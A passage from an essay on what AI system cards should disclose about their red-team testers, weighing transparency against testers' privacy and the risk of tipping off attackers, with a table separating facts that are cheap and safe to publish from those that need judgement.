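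The remedy is to publish a separate total for each attribute instead of combining attributes. In a group of 24, "eighteen held doctorates" and "six were women" are both safe, but "one woman with a doctorate in haemorrhagic fevers" is not. Naming a broad field such as "microbiology" is safer than naming a virus. A developer also has to compare each account with the last one. If two successive cards describe the same team except for one departure, and the number of virologists has dropped by one, anyone who knows who left learns what that person was testing.

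*Putting Privacy to the Test* recommends that people try to break a dataset's anonymity before its release, preferably people who did not anonymise it. For a system card, a colleague could try to identify the testers from the paragraph describing them, which might take an hour with a search engine and a professional networking site. The paper cautions that such an attempt is unlikely to find every way to identify someone, so details about testers from the smallest fields are safer in the confidential record.

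Another approach is to collect less information. *AwarenessBench* (2026) compared language models with 36 people, divided equally among high-school students, doctoral students and IT engineers. The researchers recorded only each person's age and group and published averages. This works well for a human baseline, because information that nobody collected can't leak. But in red-teaming, a developer that didn't record its testers' fields could never check whether the virologists had found more than the chemists. Developers should record more than they publish and restrict who can see the file.

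*Position* (2026), a paper on reporting fairness tests, uses the term "privacy-respecting transparency" for the aim of disclosing what researchers evaluated, under which constraints and with how much statistical confidence, without releasing the raw records. An account of testers can follow the same principle.

#### Losing willing testers

Experts might refuse to take part if they expected publicity. A university scientist may not want colleagues to know about paid work for an AI company, and there are few qualified people to replace her. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) similarly warns that excluding every expert with a conflict of interest could leave too few auditors. It recommends barring lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit, and having everyone else involved disclose any they hold.

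A card could report such interests as a group figure, for example "two of the 24 testers held shares in the developer". This would tell readers about the conflict without identifying the two people. Developers can also reduce refusals by telling testers beforehand exactly what they will publish, though it is unclear how many would still refuse.

Organisations, at least, often seem happy to be named. ControlPlane's *OpenAI*, a page on the security firm's website, advertises its red-teaming of GPT-4o and three other OpenAI products. The firm is not among the three organisations that OpenAI thanked in the GPT-4o card, perhaps because it tested a later version. When a firm publicises its work for a developer, the firm's privacy is a weak reason for the developer to withhold its name.

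#### Clues for attackers

A breakdown by field could help attackers find weaknesses. If a card reported 22 cybersecurity specialists and two chemists, someone planning a chemical attack might conclude that the chemistry safeguards were weak. In their 2024 review, Feffer and colleagues recognise that organisers withhold results for fear of giving attackers ideas. They still want reports to identify significant areas of risk that the testers knowingly did not test, because people who rely on a model need to know whether the testing covered their own use of it.

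For everyday harms, Feffer and colleagues are probably right. An attacker can find out whether a public chatbot gives bad legal advice by asking it, so they gain little from learning that no lawyer tested it, but a law firm would find this very useful. Disclosing gaps in weapons testing is riskier, so a developer could reasonably give the regulator the hours spent on each type of weapon and publish only the total. But if a gap in testing is too dangerous to mention, that is also a strong reason to do more testing before the release.

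Developers can also cite security to hide embarrassing information. Ren and colleagues note that organisations have strong reputational reasons to keep red-teaming results private. Security concerns should not stop a developer from showing the figures to a trusted government institute, so if it won't show them to anyone, it is more likely protecting its reputation.

### The minimum, and what needs judgement

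Researchers who study people already report most of the details about their participants that a system card would need to give about its testers. *Human participants in AI research* (2023) reports that researchers in psychology and human-computer interaction consider such reporting essential to responsible research. It recommends that researchers state, among other things, where and how they recruited participants, how they chose the sample, how long the study took on average, what they paid, and whether participants gave informed consent. Red-teamers are workers rather than research subjects, but the same facts about them help readers interpret their findings.

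The table separates the facts about a single campaign that a developer can nearly always publish safely and with little effort from those that need more thought.

| Subject | Cheap and safe | Needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Number | People who actually tested, and how many were the developer's own staff | Size of a team inside a security agency |
| Time | Total hours, and the share worked by the busiest few | Hours spent on each type of weapon |
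| Expertise | How many had relevant qualifications, by broad field; how many had experience of jailbreaking | Rare specialisms; languages, countries and demographic details in small groups |
| Affiliation and independence | Types of employer; whether the developer could block or edit findings; how many testers had a financial interest in it | Names of organisations with a security reason for secrecy; names of individuals, which need consent |
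| Recruitment | Who found, chose and paid the testers; the criteria; whether pay depended on results | The fee of a single person or firm |

The left-hand column lists the minimum. Reporting it takes little effort because a developer that plans and pays for a campaign should have most of these facts already, and a contractor can supply the rest. McCaslin and colleagues suggest splitting the work the same way for benchmarks, with outside evaluators filling in the parts of a report they know best.

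The hours testers work are as important as the headcount. OpenAI tells prospective members of its Red Teaming Network that even five hours in a year would be valuable. At that rate, the 480 hours in the invented example would take 96 people, and a card that gave only the headcount would make their campaign look four times as large as the one in the example, even though the total hours were the same.

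The minimum also applies to the people who judged the model's answers, if they were a different group. When a fact is missing, the developer should state in the card whether no people took part, nobody kept a record, or the information is being withheld, because readers would draw very different conclusions from each.

Names of organisations belong in the right-hand column only where secrecy has a security purpose. Otherwise a developer should publish them, since naming an organisation leaves its staff anonymous. Languages and countries are harder to classify. A total such as GPT-4o's 45 languages doesn't identify anyone in a group of more than 100, but a total for a team of six might identify someone.

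### What these facts would not show

A developer could disclose everything in the table and still have run a bad test. McCaslin and colleagues say the same of their standard, which measures the quality of reporting and can be satisfied even if the evaluations are "highly flawed". An account of the testers would still help outsiders spot some of the flaws, and Reed and colleagues expect fuller reporting to let more experts suggest better methods.

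The 24 invented testers might have had poor instructions or tested a different version of the model from the one on sale. Their 18 doctorates would show that they could recognise a dangerous answer, but not that they knew how to get one past a safeguard. Four people working 80 hours each might have tried hundreds of different ideas or kept repeating one. The figures also wouldn't show whether the developer directed the testers to the most serious risks, or whether it fixed the problems they found.

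The figures also would not show what the testers thought of the exercise. Kahn and Ovadya could have been counted together, with the same qualifications, and readers would not have known that one had seen the model become safer and the other wanted more testing. STREAM has a criterion for notable disagreements about how to interpret results. A developer could apply it to red-teaming by letting testers add a few sentences, unsigned if they prefer, about what they ran out of time to try and whether they accept the developer's conclusion. The GPT-5.5 card comes close to this when it reports that UK AISI could not verify the final cyber safeguards.
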